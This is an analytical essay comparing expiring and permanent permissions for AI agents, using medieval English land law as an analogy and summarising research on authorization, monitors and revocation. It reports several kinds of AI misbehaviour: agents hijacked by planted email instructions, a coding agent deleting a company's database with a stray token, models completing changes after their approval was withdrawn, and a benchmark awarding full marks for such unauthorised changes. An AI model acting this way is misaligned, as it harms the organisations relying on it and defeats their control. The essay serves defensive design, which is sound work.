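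Dependence on this scale mostly protects permissions that the agent needs, so it doesn't by itself create unintended authority. But it does make an agent harder to cut off if it starts to behave badly. A company could keep the end date meaningful by suspending the assistant for a day before each renewal, to check that people can still manage without it.

Renewal income is a weaker reason for fixed terms to become lasting rights in the case of AI agents. Bishops renewed leases because tenants paid them to, but a company usually earns nothing by renewing its own assistant's access. A business that sells access to its data is an exception, because its sales staff will not want a paying customer's agent to lose its connection.

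Lost records are at least as much of a problem for AI permissions as they were at Worcester, because companies rarely note why they granted a permission. Wulfric's charter set out the boundaries, the term, the witnesses and what should happen when the term ended. Most companies could not produce that much detail about an assistant's access to an old contracts folder.

Copyhold shows that records can also strengthen the holder's position. If a log shows twelve renewals in a row, the next reviewer may conclude that the access is legitimate. Noting the original purpose beside the log would help counter this.

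Courts and Parliament protected tenants because they could lose their homes or businesses if evicted. An agent has no such claim to protection, but the company that operates or sells it may have a contract. Suppose the invoice assistant's vendor has a three-year contract that requires the customer to provide access to the mailbox, but the permission lasts only 90 days. If the customer lets the permission lapse, the agent will lose access immediately, but the customer may have to pay for breaking the contract. The customer will therefore probably keep renewing the permission until the three years are up.

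The customer can avoid this by agreeing with the vendor at the start that the vendor has no right to continued access and no claim if a permission lapses. A business landlord and tenant can similarly agree to exclude the right to renew. The vendor might reasonably ask for something in return, such as notice or a fair refund rule.

Regulators can also loosen an end date because customers find it inconvenient. When people in the UK let a budgeting app read their bank account, the rules used to make them log in to the bank again every 90 days. Some didn't bother, and their apps lost access. In 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority decided to replace the repeat login with a request from the app to reconfirm consent. The 90-day limit remained, but the company behind the app, which wants customers to renew, now runs the check.

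### What "precedent" means here

In court, a precedent is an earlier decision that later judges may have to follow. A renewed permission doesn't bind anybody in this way, so "precedent" needs a different meaning in the claim that expiring permissions set a better one.

Renewal could become a habit. If a sponsor has extended the assistant's access every quarter for three years, she will probably do so again, and her colleagues may copy her. An end date gives them a regular chance to break the habit, but people can get used to renewing too, as they did with the church leases. A company that sometimes lets permissions lapse, and finds that nothing terrible happens, builds a more useful habit than one that only sends out renewal notices.

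"Precedent" could also mean a technical default. English lawyers use the word for a model document that they adapt for each new client, and software teams use templates in a similar way. If a company's template for new agents has no end date, the next fifty agents will probably have none either, even if nobody decided that they should be permanent. A 90-day limit in the template would be copied just as easily. This is the strongest sense in which expiring permissions can set a better precedent, because a default applies even when people aren't paying attention.

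The remaining possibility is that a court enforces an expectation of renewal. English courts can sometimes hold a person to an assurance if someone else has reasonably relied on it and would suffer if it were withdrawn. Past renewals alone are usually weak evidence of such an assurance, but a vendor has a stronger case if the customer has also said "we always renew" and encouraged the vendor to hire staff or buy equipment on that basis. A short permission doesn't cancel such a promise, so the customer's negotiators need to know which permissions it intends to let lapse.

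## What a successor must do before taking over

The vendor might replace the invoice assistant's AI model in May. The assistant would keep its name, its account and the 60 days left on its permission to read the mailbox, but a different model would decide which emails are invoices and what to do with the strange ones. Unless somebody intervenes, the new model gets all the access the company gave the old one.

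In medieval England, a lord would hear that his tenant had died and would expect a payment called relief before the heir took up the land. Relief began as part of the lord's decision about whether to accept the heir, and on what terms, but it became a fixed fee. A fixed fee is a poor model for a company that wants to know whether a new version of its assistant is safe to use.

### From a bargain to a fixed charge

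When a knight or baron died in the early twelfth century, his land usually reached the next holder in these steps:

1. The lord could take the land into his own hands, and he kept the rents and crops in the meantime.
2. The heir came forward. If he was under age, the lord normally kept the land as his guardian until he grew up.
3. The heir did homage, which meant kneeling, putting his hands between the lord's and becoming the lord's man.
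4. The heir paid the relief or promised to pay it.
5. The lord put him in possession of the land.

The heir and the lord could negotiate the amount of the relief, but the lord had the stronger position because delay cost only the heir money.

Henry II changed the order of these steps in 1176. Under the Assize of Northampton, a free tenant's heir was to keep whatever his father had possessed on the day he died, and settle the relief with the lord afterwards. If the lord kept him out, the heir could bring an action called mort d'ancestor in the king's court. Twelve local men then answered three set questions: whether the heir's father, or another close relative, had died in possession of land that could pass to heirs, whether the death had occurred since a certain date, and whether the claimant was the nearest heir. If they answered yes to all three, the heir got the land, regardless of whether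 he would make a good tenant.

This didn't help the barons, who held their land directly from the king and had no higher court in which to sue him, so they still had to bargain. In 1205 Nicholas de Stuteville agreed to pay King John for his family's lands. Historians usually give the sum as 10,000 marks, or about £6,667.

John also took large sums for other favours. According to *Clause 55*, a commentary on Magna Carta, Peter de Brus offered him 1,000 marks in 1200 to undo an exchange of land that Henry II had imposed. Richard FitzNigel, Henry's treasurer, had described people who made such offers as putting themselves in debt "voluntarily", though an heir might have felt he had little choice while the king held his land.

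In 1215, Magna Carta limited what heirs owed. In the Magna Carta Project's translation, the heir to an earl's or a baron's whole barony owed £100. The heir to a knight's fee, roughly the land that supported one knight, owed 100 shillings (£5) "at the most", and anyone who owed less by custom was to pay less. Stuteville had agreed to pay nearly 67 times the new charge for a barony. An heir who had been the king's ward paid nothing when he came of age, because the king had already received the income from his land.

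### When inheritance became a right

Well before 1176, sons usually got their fathers' land. Historians disagree about whether the sons had a right to it or only a good chance of a new grant from the lord.

The legal historian Samuel Thorne argued in 1959 that there was no true right of inheritance until about 1200. In his view, homage created a bond for the tenant's lifetime, and relief was the payment for a fresh grant to the heir. *The Legal Framework of English Feudalism* (Milsom, 1976) also treats the lord's acceptance as central. Palmer explains Milsom's theory in a long review of the book, *The Feudal Framework of English Law* (1981). In this account, custom made inheritance fairly secure, but a lord's court could still turn away an heir who was unsuitable or came too late. Henry II only wanted lords to follow their own customs, but once royal judges were supervising them, those customs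 became rules that allowed no exceptions.

Palmer illustrates this with the case of Countess Amice. Before their divorce, her husband had put a tenant on some of her land. After the divorce, she looked into the tenant's claim, decided he had none against her, and evicted him. The king's court held that she needed a royal writ to challenge him. A procedure designed to protect tenants whom a lord had accepted now protected one she had never chosen.

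Palmer prefers Milsom's account to older ones but thinks the change began earlier, with the settlement of 1153 that ended a civil war. The settlement promised to restore land to families who had lost it. A tenant might therefore possess land that an outsider had a right to claim when the tenant died, so the lord's acceptance was no longer the only source of title.

Hudson (1996), in *Maitland and Anglo-Norman Law*, points out that people argued from accepted norms in court before Henry II's reign. Hudson also quotes the Victorian historian F. W. Maitland's remark that lacking a remedy in the king's court "is not equivalent to not having rights". In other work, Hudson argues that these norms already gave heirs considerable security.

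The court records don't settle the matter. Milsom explains that the early rolls usually contain only the claimant's formal case and the defendant's general denial, which leave out most of what happened. A lord's reasons for refusing an heir would rarely appear.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a right. Heirs had a right to inherit early in the twelfth century if it was enough that lords nearly always followed the custom. If an heir also needed a way to overrule his lord, Henry II's reforms are a better starting point. Companies can likewise have an administrator who nearly always lets a new version of an agent keep the old permissions but reviews unusual cases, or they can have software transfer the permissions automatically.

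### A fee and a test

By paying relief, an heir showed that he could raise money, but not that he was loyal, could manage an estate or would perform the services he owed. Before the amount was fixed, a lord who disliked an heir could demand more than the heir could pay. Once it was fixed at £100 for a barony, an heir who had the money was entitled to inherit whatever the king thought of him.

This was an improvement for landholders, since kings and lords had often used their discretion to extract money from families. Judges later limited the entry fines that copyholders paid for similar reasons. But a company's refusal of a new version of its AI assistant deprives no one of land. The company can keep using the old version or do the work by hand, so it has good reason to keep the power to refuse.

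Companies can easily recreate relief, the payment an heir made to take over a barony, without charging money. If every new version of an agent needs a completed security form, and nobody has ever rejected one, the form takes some effort to fill in and then the permissions pass to the new version, much as the barony passed to an heir who paid.

The company could give each new version a fixed test of 200 old invoices, including a few fraudulent ones, and require it to get at least 198 right and flag every fraud. Using the same standard every time leaves no room for favouritism, but a bad version still fails. Medieval landholders had no equivalent. Succession either depended on a lord's judgement, with all its abuses, or was close to automatic.

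### Which changes a permission survives

An heir was obviously a different person from the dead tenant, but an agent can change piece by piece while keeping the same name. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls the problem of deciding when an old grant should survive such a change "authorization continuity." It sorts these changes into six overlapping kinds, shown here with examples from the invoice assistant.

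| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions, skills or memory | The vendor replaces the model | Assess the agent again, and continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Tools and access | The assistant gets a payment tool | Recalculate what it can do, then narrow the grant or request a limited new one |
| Delegation | It starts a sub-agent | Give the sub-agent less authority and tie it to its task |
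| Stage of the task | It moves from drafting invoices to paying them | Use separate authority for each stage |
| Trusted content | It saves text from a supplier's email as a lasting instruction | Track where the text came from and review it before high-impact actions |
| Safeguards | Somebody turns off the approval step | Block the agent until someone outside it authorises the change |

The fourth kind is easy to miss because the agent itself may not have changed. An assistant that starts paying invoices can do far more damage than one that drafts them, even with the same model and tools.

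Under Zhang and Zhang's scheme, the company fixes three things when it makes a grant. It lists the kinds of change that the grant survives. It sets a ceiling, *B*, which contains everything the agent could ever do under the grant. It also chooses the authority that is active at the start, which must lie within the ceiling. Later, software can propose a different level of authority, and a monitor outside the agent applies this rule:

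*P* = proposed authority ∩ *B*

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets, so *P*, the agent's active authority, contains only actions that are both in the proposal and under the ceiling.

Suppose the ceiling allows the assistant to read the mailbox, draft invoices and make payments of up to £500. At first, only reading and drafting are active. After a month of good drafts, the software proposes to add the payments and the power to delete mail. The overlap between the proposal and the ceiling includes the payments but not deletion, which the company could allow only by issuing a new grant. The software can reduce the assistant's authority at any time, but an increase requires evidence of a kind the company specified at the start.

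The ceiling has to stay fixed because an agent often produces the evidence about itself. Its test results and error rates may come from the same session that would gain authority from them. An assistant with instructions planted by an attacker might draft invoices perfectly for a month, then misuse the payment permission it had earned. Zhang and Zhang therefore treat such evidence as a way to manage reliability and rely on the ceiling for security. Unless the evidence comes from somebody the agent can't influence, the company should assume that a hijacked assistant could get permission to make the £500 payments.

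The list of permitted changes works separately from the ceiling. If the list doesn't include a new model, the monitor suspends the grant before the assistant's next protected action, even if that action is only reading the mailbox. The May update would then stop the assistant until the company had dealt with it.

Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can push its protected actions past the ceiling. The proof is a short chain. The effects that an action really has lie within the effects the monitor checked, which lie within *P*, which lies within *B*. This relies on four assumptions:

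- Every protected action goes through the monitor.
- The monitor's description of an action covers everything the action will really do.
- Authority that the agent passes on also stays under a ceiling that a user issued.
- The agent can't tamper with the monitor.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy. A vendor might change a payment tool to send a copy of each invoice to an outside server without renaming the tool. If the monitor still describes the action as "pay an invoice", the proof no longer applies.

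The result shows only that the new model's mistakes stay under the ceiling, not that the model is good. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how the scheme performs, but they suggest recording how often grants survive changes, how often harmless changes suspend them, and how often users have to approve an agent again.

In the detailed version of the model, a grant expires after a set number of protected actions rather than on a date. This resembles the medieval grant that lasted until the holder had taken £40 from the land, though Zhang and Zhang note that a company could use both an action limit and a date.

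### When one agent becomes two

Zhang and Zhang leave open what happens when an agent has several successors. Zhu and Wang (2026) address this in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*. In their example, an agent with permission to spend up to 100 units produces two modified copies, and each passes the check a single replacement would have to pass. If each copy inherits that permission, together they can spend up to 200 units, although nobody decided to raise the limit.

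English inheritance avoided this because land can't be copied. When a baron left two daughters and no son, they divided the barony. Magna Carta set the relief at £100 for the "heir or heirs" to a whole barony, so the two sisters owed £100 between them. In 1222 Richard, son of William de Scalers, owed relief for half a barony and probably paid £50.

Zhu and Wang make software permissions behave more like land. A ledger outside the agents records every version, its parent and what it has spent. The ledger enforces this rule for the budget:

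amount spent so far + amounts left to all active versions ≤ original grant

The following example applies it to a budget of 100 units.

| Event | Spent so far | Left to active versions |
|---|---|---|
| The original agent spends 25 | 25 | 75 |
| It splits into two copies | 25 | 40 and 35 |
| The first copy spends 30 | 55 | 10 and 35 |
| The company returns the first copy to its old software | 55 | 10 and 35 |

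When the agent is replaced or splits into two copies, the ledger shuts off the original and activates each successor in a single step. If these steps were separate, a crash between them could leave the old and new versions both able to make payments.

The last row of the table shows a rollback, in which a company restores earlier software because the new version is faulty. The restored software may be identical to what ran before, but the ledger treats it as a new version. It therefore receives only the 10 units its immediate predecessor had left, rather than the 40 that the first copy started with.

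If the company revokes the original agent's authority, its copies lose theirs too, as sub-agents would. If a copy was offline at the time, the ledger checks the copy's whole line of descent when the copy next tries to make a payment, and blocks the payment. Ordinary retirement doesn't cancel the copies' authority, because then no successor could work. If the company wants a descendant of the revoked agent to continue, it has to issue a new grant that doesn't depend on the old one.

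No version can approve its own promotion. The approval must come from somebody whom the proposer of the change doesn't control. A company can also give the new version fewer permissions than the old one had, so replacing the assistant is a natural time to drop its access to the contracts folder. However, an administrator in a hurry will probably copy the old settings.

Zhu and Wang prove six results about the overall budget, splitting, revocation, handover, rollback and self-approval. The proofs rest on ten assumptions, including that every important action passes through the control system, that the ledger lists every descendant, and that nobody can forge the ledger's records.

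The prototype only partly meets these assumptions. It checks against a fixed list that the proposer and the approver are under separate control, but it doesn't verify callers' identities. It also lets only one active copy hold a given permission, so two active copies of the invoice assistant could not both hold the same permission to read the mailbox. This would rule out an obvious reason for making copies. Zhu and Wang's mathematics allows shared permissions with a count of holders, but the prototype doesn't implement them.

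Zhu and Wang tested the prototype on 32 cases with answers fixed in advance, of which it should allow 14 and refuse 18. It got all 32 right, through two different ways of sending it commands. They also compared it with simplified versions of other rules:

| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Keep the permission while the session lasts | 14 |
| Refuse any version that has changed at all | 18 |
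| Check each new version separately against a fixed ceiling | 29 |
| Revoke access along the chain of delegation | 23 |
| Zhu and Wang's full system | 32 |

Of the first two rules, keeping the permission allowed all 18 bad cases, and refusing every changed version blocked all 14 good ones. The third rule did well because most of the cases involve a single successor. Its three errors included the split that doubles a budget. Zhu and Wang chose the mix of cases to cover different kinds of change, so these scores don't show how often each rule would fail in a real company.

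In another test, they stopped the program at 16 points during a handover. It always recovered with either the old version or the new one active, never both. They also connected the system to two existing programs that can modify themselves, made one real change with each, and got the same 32 decisions. These tests are useful checks that the prototype follows its own rules, but they don't cover a ledger spread across several machines, which a large company would probably need.

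### Working out the authority afresh

Both these schemes start from an existing grant and limit what a changed agent can do with it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes recalculating the agent's authority whenever something relevant changes. The company or user still sets a ceiling. Below it, the agent has as much authority as the current evidence justifies under the company's policy.

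Shajari separates the validity of evidence from its relevance to present conditions. Suppose the company tested the assistant on 500 invoices in April, and nobody disputes the result. After the model changes in May, the April test is still a valid record, but it describes a model the company no longer uses. A policy could then limit the assistant to drafting until somebody repeats the test. If the new model passes, the assistant could get its payment authority back without a new grant.

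An agent's permissions can be narrowed even if its software hasn't changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets. After a severe market disruption, the agent could have a lower trading limit or need a person to approve each order.

Each change in the agent's authority gets a new version number, so that the system doesn't act on old approvals. For example, an order might receive approval under version 41 and wait in a queue. If the trading limit falls before the order goes out, the version becomes 42, and the system rejects the order and requires a new decision.

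This is closer to the lord's early choice about an heir than to a fixed relief, except that the decision depends on evidence rather than money and favour. It also needs more record-keeping, because somebody has to record which permissions depend on which tests, and which tests depend on the model, the tools or the working conditions. If nobody recorded that the April test depended on the old model, nothing would trigger a review of the payments.

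Shajari tested a prototype in controlled scenarios with one set of trading rules and a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, ignored changes that didn't matter, and stopped out-of-date orders before they reached the broker. Shajari doesn't claim that the results carry over to other fields. The results also don't show what would happen with a real broker, where an order could be going through at the moment the limit changed.

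### How often to check

An agent that saves memories changes too often to be checked carefully after every change. Suppose, for illustration, that the invoice assistant works 250 days a year and saves 20 memories a day, and that its model changes monthly and its tools change four times a year. That makes 5,016 changes a year. At a minute each, checking them all would take about 84 hours, and a reviewer who saw 20 trivial changes a day would soon approve them without looking.

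If the company checked only the 16 changes to the model and tools, it could spend two hours on each, or 32 hours in total. These checks would be much better, but they would miss false instructions that the assistant had picked up from emails. To catch those, the company could review memories that come from outside text and could affect payments. If one memory in 100 fits that description, there would be 50 a year. At five minutes each, reviewing them would add about four hours.

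This division is more sensible than checking everything or nothing, but it depends on the software tracking where each memory came from. The company also has to know when the model changes. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor could replace it without any change visible to the company, so the contract should require notice.

A successor can be checked while its predecessor keeps working. Zhu and Wang keep a new version in quarantine, with no authority to act, while others gather evidence about it. For example, the old assistant could continue processing the day's invoices while the new one practised on last year's, with only a brief pause for the handover. Lords couldn't run such a trial, because an heir came forward only after the old tenant had died.

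As with renewals, high-risk permissions deserve the most attention. If the new model will be able to send payments, the company should test it before the handover, because it may be impossible to recover money sent by mistake.

The new version should also get only the time its predecessor had left. If the May update comes 30 days into a 90-day permission, the new model should have 60 days, just as a copy inherits only the unspent part of a budget. If every monthly update restarted the 90 days, the permission would never expire.

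## What expiry leaves untouched

Suppose the company manages the invoice assistant's access well. The permission to make payments lasts 90 days, a sponsor who understands the work decides on each renewal, and a replacement model gets only the days the old one had left. In the second week, the assistant reads an email with planted instructions and pays a fraudster. The company still needed the permission and nobody had forgotten about it, so an end date eleven weeks away did not prevent the payment.

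### Harm before the end date

At 60 calls a minute, an agent can make 3,600 calls in an hour and nearly 7.8 million in 90 days. A thief who copies a one-hour token can therefore make at most 3,600 calls at that rate. But an agent misled by an attacker can keep renewing its token until the permission ends or somebody stops it.

An agent can sometimes do serious damage with a single call. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, along with its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud company Railway, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that the agent had found, on a developer's machine, a long-lived token that worked for the whole account. The founder wrote, in a post copied on Readwise,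 that PocketOS had created the token for routine work on its web domains and didn't know it could delete data.

A one-hour token would probably have expired before the agent found it, so a shorter term might well have helped. But an agent with a new token could still have deleted the database within the first minute. Limiting the token to domain settings would have prevented it from being used to delete the database, regardless of its age. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that Railway later recovered the data. Railway also changed its system to give customers 48 hours to undo such a deletion.

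Faster agents make even very short-lived permissions risky. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) simulates a sales agent that makes 100 calls in each step of simulated time. The company revokes the agent's permission at the start, and the simulation counts the calls that still go through.

| Rule | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|
| Token lasts 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Agent checks its permission every 23 steps | 2,400 |
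| Server sends out the revocation at once, and it takes 5 steps to arrive | 500 |
| Token lasts for 50 calls | 50 |

These results come mostly from multiplication, because the simulated agent works at a constant speed, but they still show why a limit on calls can work better than a limit on time. The overhead is modest. About 2% of calls need an extra trip to the server with a limit of 50 calls, and 10% do with a limit of 10.

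The advantage disappears for slower agents. In another of Parakhin's simulations, with ten agents that each acted about half the time, the call limit allowed about 32 unauthorised calls, the time limit 30 and prompt revocation 15. The call limit also works only if somebody has revoked the permission. Otherwise, the agent asks for another 50 calls and gets them. Parakhin also points out that an attacker could choose the 50 most damaging calls.

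A spending limit works even if nobody has noticed a problem. If the assistant can make payments of up to £500, it could send £1.8 million in an hour at one payment a second. If the company also sets a total of £5,000 a day, it can lose at most £5,000 on the first day. The loss could reach £450,000 if the fraud goes unnoticed for the full 90 days, so the length of the term matters for later misuse. A limit on the total for the whole permission would cap the loss regardless of the term.

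The review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an AI travel agent that may spend up to $1,500 on a flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The amount is the easiest part to enforce, because existing tokens can carry some spending limits. The review found no standard way to send the payment service the rest of the task, such as the destination and date, so a $900 flight to the wrong city might go through.

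Setting a useful limit on reading is harder still. An agent can combine a calendar, a contact list and some emails to work out something that none of them reveals alone. The review lists seven requirements for controlling agents' access and finds that limits on this kind of combination are the least developed.

### Approvals that no longer fit the facts

An approval can become wrong long before it expires because something else has changed. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes to deal with this through commit-time authorization, a check made immediately before an action takes effect. His earlier system, PORTICO, withdraws access when a task ends.

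The main example is a ticket, which is a record of a piece of work:

1. The ticket is at version 7. Somebody approves a change to it, and this becomes approval 3.
2. Another person edits the ticket, which moves to version 8.
3. A reviewer gives approval 4 for the same change at version 8, then withdraws it.
4. The agent submits the change. Nobody has withdrawn approval 3.

The service could check separately whether the agent has a live approval and whether it has evidence for the current version. Approval 3 satisfies the first test and the paperwork for approval 4 satisfies the second, so the change would go through, although no live approval covers version 8. Commit-time authorization requires a single approval to meet all the conditions. Approval 3 fails because it was for version 7, and approval 4 fails because the reviewer withdrew it.

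The service checks up to five conditions. The approval must still be live, the facts behind it must be current, and any earlier steps it depends on must be complete. The request must match exactly what the person approved, and the branch of work it belongs to must not have been cancelled. The service makes these checks and the change in one indivisible step, so nothing can alter in between.

Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 published security fixes from three agent products. In five cases, an approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it. For example, a user of the agent program OpenClaw could approve running a script, and the approval still worked after somebody rewrote the script. A rewrite can happen a minute after the approval, so even a short expiry date would give little protection. In the other 12 cases, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what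 the agent ran. Thirteen of the 17 fixes were for OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents would notice such changes themselves by giving five models 18 tasks, such as updating a record. The models were instructed to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the person or service in charge withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. Each model faced 36 such events in each of three versions of the test. In one version it got no signal, in another it received a notice, and in the third it had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority.

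| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused some of the requests on security grounds.

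The first column makes the agents look more careless than they were, because in 22 of the 36 cases they had no way to find out about the change. In the other 14, they could have found out with their ordinary tools, and GPT still completed eight of those tasks without authority.

A timely notice almost solved the problem for GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but helped the other two less. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures happened because it sent the change together with the preparatory step, before a notice could reach it. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 cases, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

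A company that measures only whether tasks get done would miss these failures. In a separate test with three customer service tasks, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the agent's authority just before it made a change. GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma made the change anyway in all three tasks, and the benchmark's official scorer gave them full marks.

When the service itself made the check, it refused every unauthorised change. This result was guaranteed because the service and the scoring followed the same rule, but it shows that the check can work without the agent's cooperation. The software that selects a valid approval added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro compared it with a service that made the same checks directly, so this figure leaves out the time the checks take.

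A strict check can also block changes that people wanted. In one test, each of the five models sent two changes to the same ticket in one message. Both had been approved at version 7, but the first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the service refused the second. The person who approved both may well have meant both to go through. A company could tie approvals to particular fields instead of the whole ticket, but then it has to work out in advance which fields matter.

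Commit-time authorization could also stop the assistant from using some permissions it no longer needs. If the company records that the contracts folder is available only while the audit is open, the assistant's attempts to read the folder after the audit will fail, provided somebody has closed the audit in the records.

Santos-Grueiro's design itself relies on expiry when one service holds the approvals and another holds the tickets. The approval service issues a single-use reservation that covers one exact change and lasts perhaps ten seconds. If the reviewer withdraws the approval during that time, the reservation still works.

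### What remains after access ends

When its permission to read the mailbox expires, the assistant can't fetch more mail, but whatever it has already copied stays where it is. If it set up a rule that forwards invoices to an outside address, the mail system keeps forwarding them. A user account or API key it created may keep working for years. Parakhin similarly notes that an agent that has read 50 records still has their contents in memory after it loses access.

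Work that the agent has handed to another system can also continue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. Its owner then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the program stop. A remote worker can still use the message already in the queue to complete the reservation.

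Zhu and Wang propose a barrier at each service that can make a lasting change. In their tests, an action that the agent had already scheduled went through in all three runs without a barrier. Two of those runs only cancelled the task, and the third only stopped new authority. The barrier blocked the action in four other runs, including one after a restart. If a service doesn't supply enough evidence that the work has stopped, their system reports the work's status as unknown rather than stopped.

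Blocking every queued action when a permission ends is sometimes wrong. If the assistant schedules a proper payment on Wednesday to go out on Friday, and its permission expires on Thursday, the company probably still wants the supplier to be paid. If the company revoked the permission because of fraud, it wants the payment blocked. The system therefore needs to record why the permission ended as well as when.

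Landlords had the same difficulty with tenants who damaged the land. When a lease ended, the landlord got the land back without the oaks the tenant had felled or the house he had pulled down, and the tenant could already be gone. The law called such damage waste, and the Statute of Marlborough (1267) forbade leaseholders to commit it without permission. The 1278 statute that let leaseholders intervene in some lawsuits also made a tenant who committed waste pay three times the damage and give up the part of the land he had spoiled.

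A tenant could still take a reasonable amount of wood for fuel and repairs, so the law controlled what he did during the term as well as when he had to leave. Courts could also step in before the damage was complete. In *Vane v Lord Barnard* (1716), a father held Raby Castle for life, with his son to follow, under a grant that excused him from ordinary liability for waste. He fell out with his son and had workmen strip the lead, iron, glass and doors from the castle. The Court of Chancery ordered him to stop and to repair it.

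Compensation is less useful against an agent. An agent has no money, so the company would have to claim against the vendor under its contract, if it could claim against anyone. The damage may also be harder to find than trees cut down on a landlord's estate, because copying a customer list leaves the original unchanged.

The company therefore has to do more before and during the term. It can set any account or key the assistant creates to expire at the same time as the assistant's own permission, and log the forwarding rules and scheduled jobs that will need cleaning up. If the company no longer trusts an agent, it should also change any passwords that agent has read. Railway's 48-hour delay helps with deletions, but an email that has already reached a stranger has no equivalent safeguard, so the assistant should need a person's approval to send sensitive files outside the company.

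### Work that stops halfway

An end date can also cut off access that people still need. Lucidworks, which sells search software, permanently lost about an hour of customers' usage data on 27 July 2026 because a certificate had expired, according to its *SaaS Platform User Interface and Signals Beacon Disruption* (2026). A month later, some Microsoft 365 customers lost access to the service. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) suggests that another expired certificate was the cause, though this is an inference from the error messages.

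In a survey by DigiCert (2026), more than a third of organisations had suffered an outage from an expired certificate in the past year. DigiCert sells certificates and software to manage them, so it has an interest in the result, but the problem is clearly common. The survey covered certificates rather than agents' permissions, but a missed renewal would cut off an agent in much the same way, and a company with hundreds of agents will have many renewals to keep track of.

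For an agent, permission that ends partway through a task can be worse than permission that starts late. Suppose the assistant has 100 payments to make at ten seconds each, and its permission has 12 minutes left. It makes 72 payments before losing access. If somebody renews the permission the next day and the assistant restarts the batch from the beginning, 72 suppliers get paid twice.

In land law, a tenant who had sown a crop but lost the land before the harvest could sometimes come back to harvest it, a right called emblements. He or his executors had this right if his tenancy ended at a time he couldn't have predicted, such as the death of the person whose life set its length. A tenant for a fixed number of years normally had no such right, because he knew the end date when he planted.

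The same distinction applies to agents. If a permission expires on a set date, the program can check how much time is left and ask for a renewal before it starts the batch. If an event or a revocation ends the permission without warning, the company may want to give the program a short time to finish the current payment and record where the batch stopped. It should not do this if it revoked the permission because it suspected fraud.

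Asking for approval more often would add to consent fatigue, but asking too rarely lets old authority continue after it should have ended. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests matching the checks to the risk. Routine reading can go ahead with a narrow token and a log, while the service checks medium-risk actions itself. A person approves payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders. The review leaves how many requests are too many as an open research question. For the invoice assistant, a person could judge one complete payment list more easily than 100 separate requests, and approving it before the batch starts would avoid leaving the batch half finished.

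Agents can sometimes carry on usefully after a refusal. In another part of Santos-Grueiro's commit-time study, agents fixed bugs in a software library and then tried to publish the result. The owner withdrew approval for the live version without telling them. Their instructions said that if this happened, they should publish to a separate test version, which they had approval to do. GPT, Fable and Sonnet made 12 attempts in total. After the service refused to publish to the live version, they published to the test version in 11 attempts and stopped in the other. Qwen and Gemma rarely got far enough to publish anything.

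The agents did well partly because their instructions named the alternative. In the earlier test with 18 tasks, 42 of the changes left a permitted way to finish, such as getting the current version of a record, but the agents had to find it themselves. GPT found it in 30 cases, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable found it in all 29 cases where Anthropic's service answered its requests.

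A company can therefore soften an expiry by telling the agent what it may do next. When the assistant loses its payment permission, for example, it could save the remaining payments as drafts for a clerk. The company should also delete old credentials, because an agent that has just lost access could use a stray token like the one the PocketOS agent found.

### Revoking permanent permissions instead

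The main alternative to expiry is to grant permissions with no end date and revoke them promptly when the need ends. If the audit finishes on day 10, an attentive administrator can remove access to the contracts folder that afternoon, whereas a 90-day permission would last another 80 days. With permanent permissions, nobody has to process renewals, and no agent loses access because a sponsor was on holiday.

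The difficulty is that somebody has to notice. In the Drift break-in, the thefts began 12 days before Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens.

Software can notice some problems faster than people can. In another of Parakhin's simulations, an agent suddenly starts making far more calls than usual, and a monitor automatically revokes its permission. The monitor and a limit of 100 calls per token together allowed about 16 unauthorised calls. A time limit alone allowed 2,951, but the comparison is unfair because the token was set to last ten times as long as the simulation.

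Monitoring works less well for permissions that nobody needs. An agent that has stopped using the contracts folder produces no unusual calls, so the monitor has nothing to detect until an intruder arrives. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists events that should trigger revocation, including the end of a task, a leaked credential, a change to the agent and the removal of a tool. A company could automate revocation for many of these events, but somebody would still have to record that the task had ended.

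Revocation often takes effect only when a token expires, because a service that checks tokens offline may never be notified of the revocation. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revocation in this case as extremely hard or even impossible. One solution is to issue tokens that last five minutes and to stop replacing them after a revocation.

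Revocation can also interrupt legitimate work, and with less warning. In October 2026 the certificate company GoDaddy revoked more than 400,000 certificates because of a fault in how it had issued them, although no attacker had compromised them. Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026) reproduces a notice from one affected company, Etail Solutions, which was still arranging a replacement when the incident began. With an expiry date, the company could have arranged the replacement in advance.

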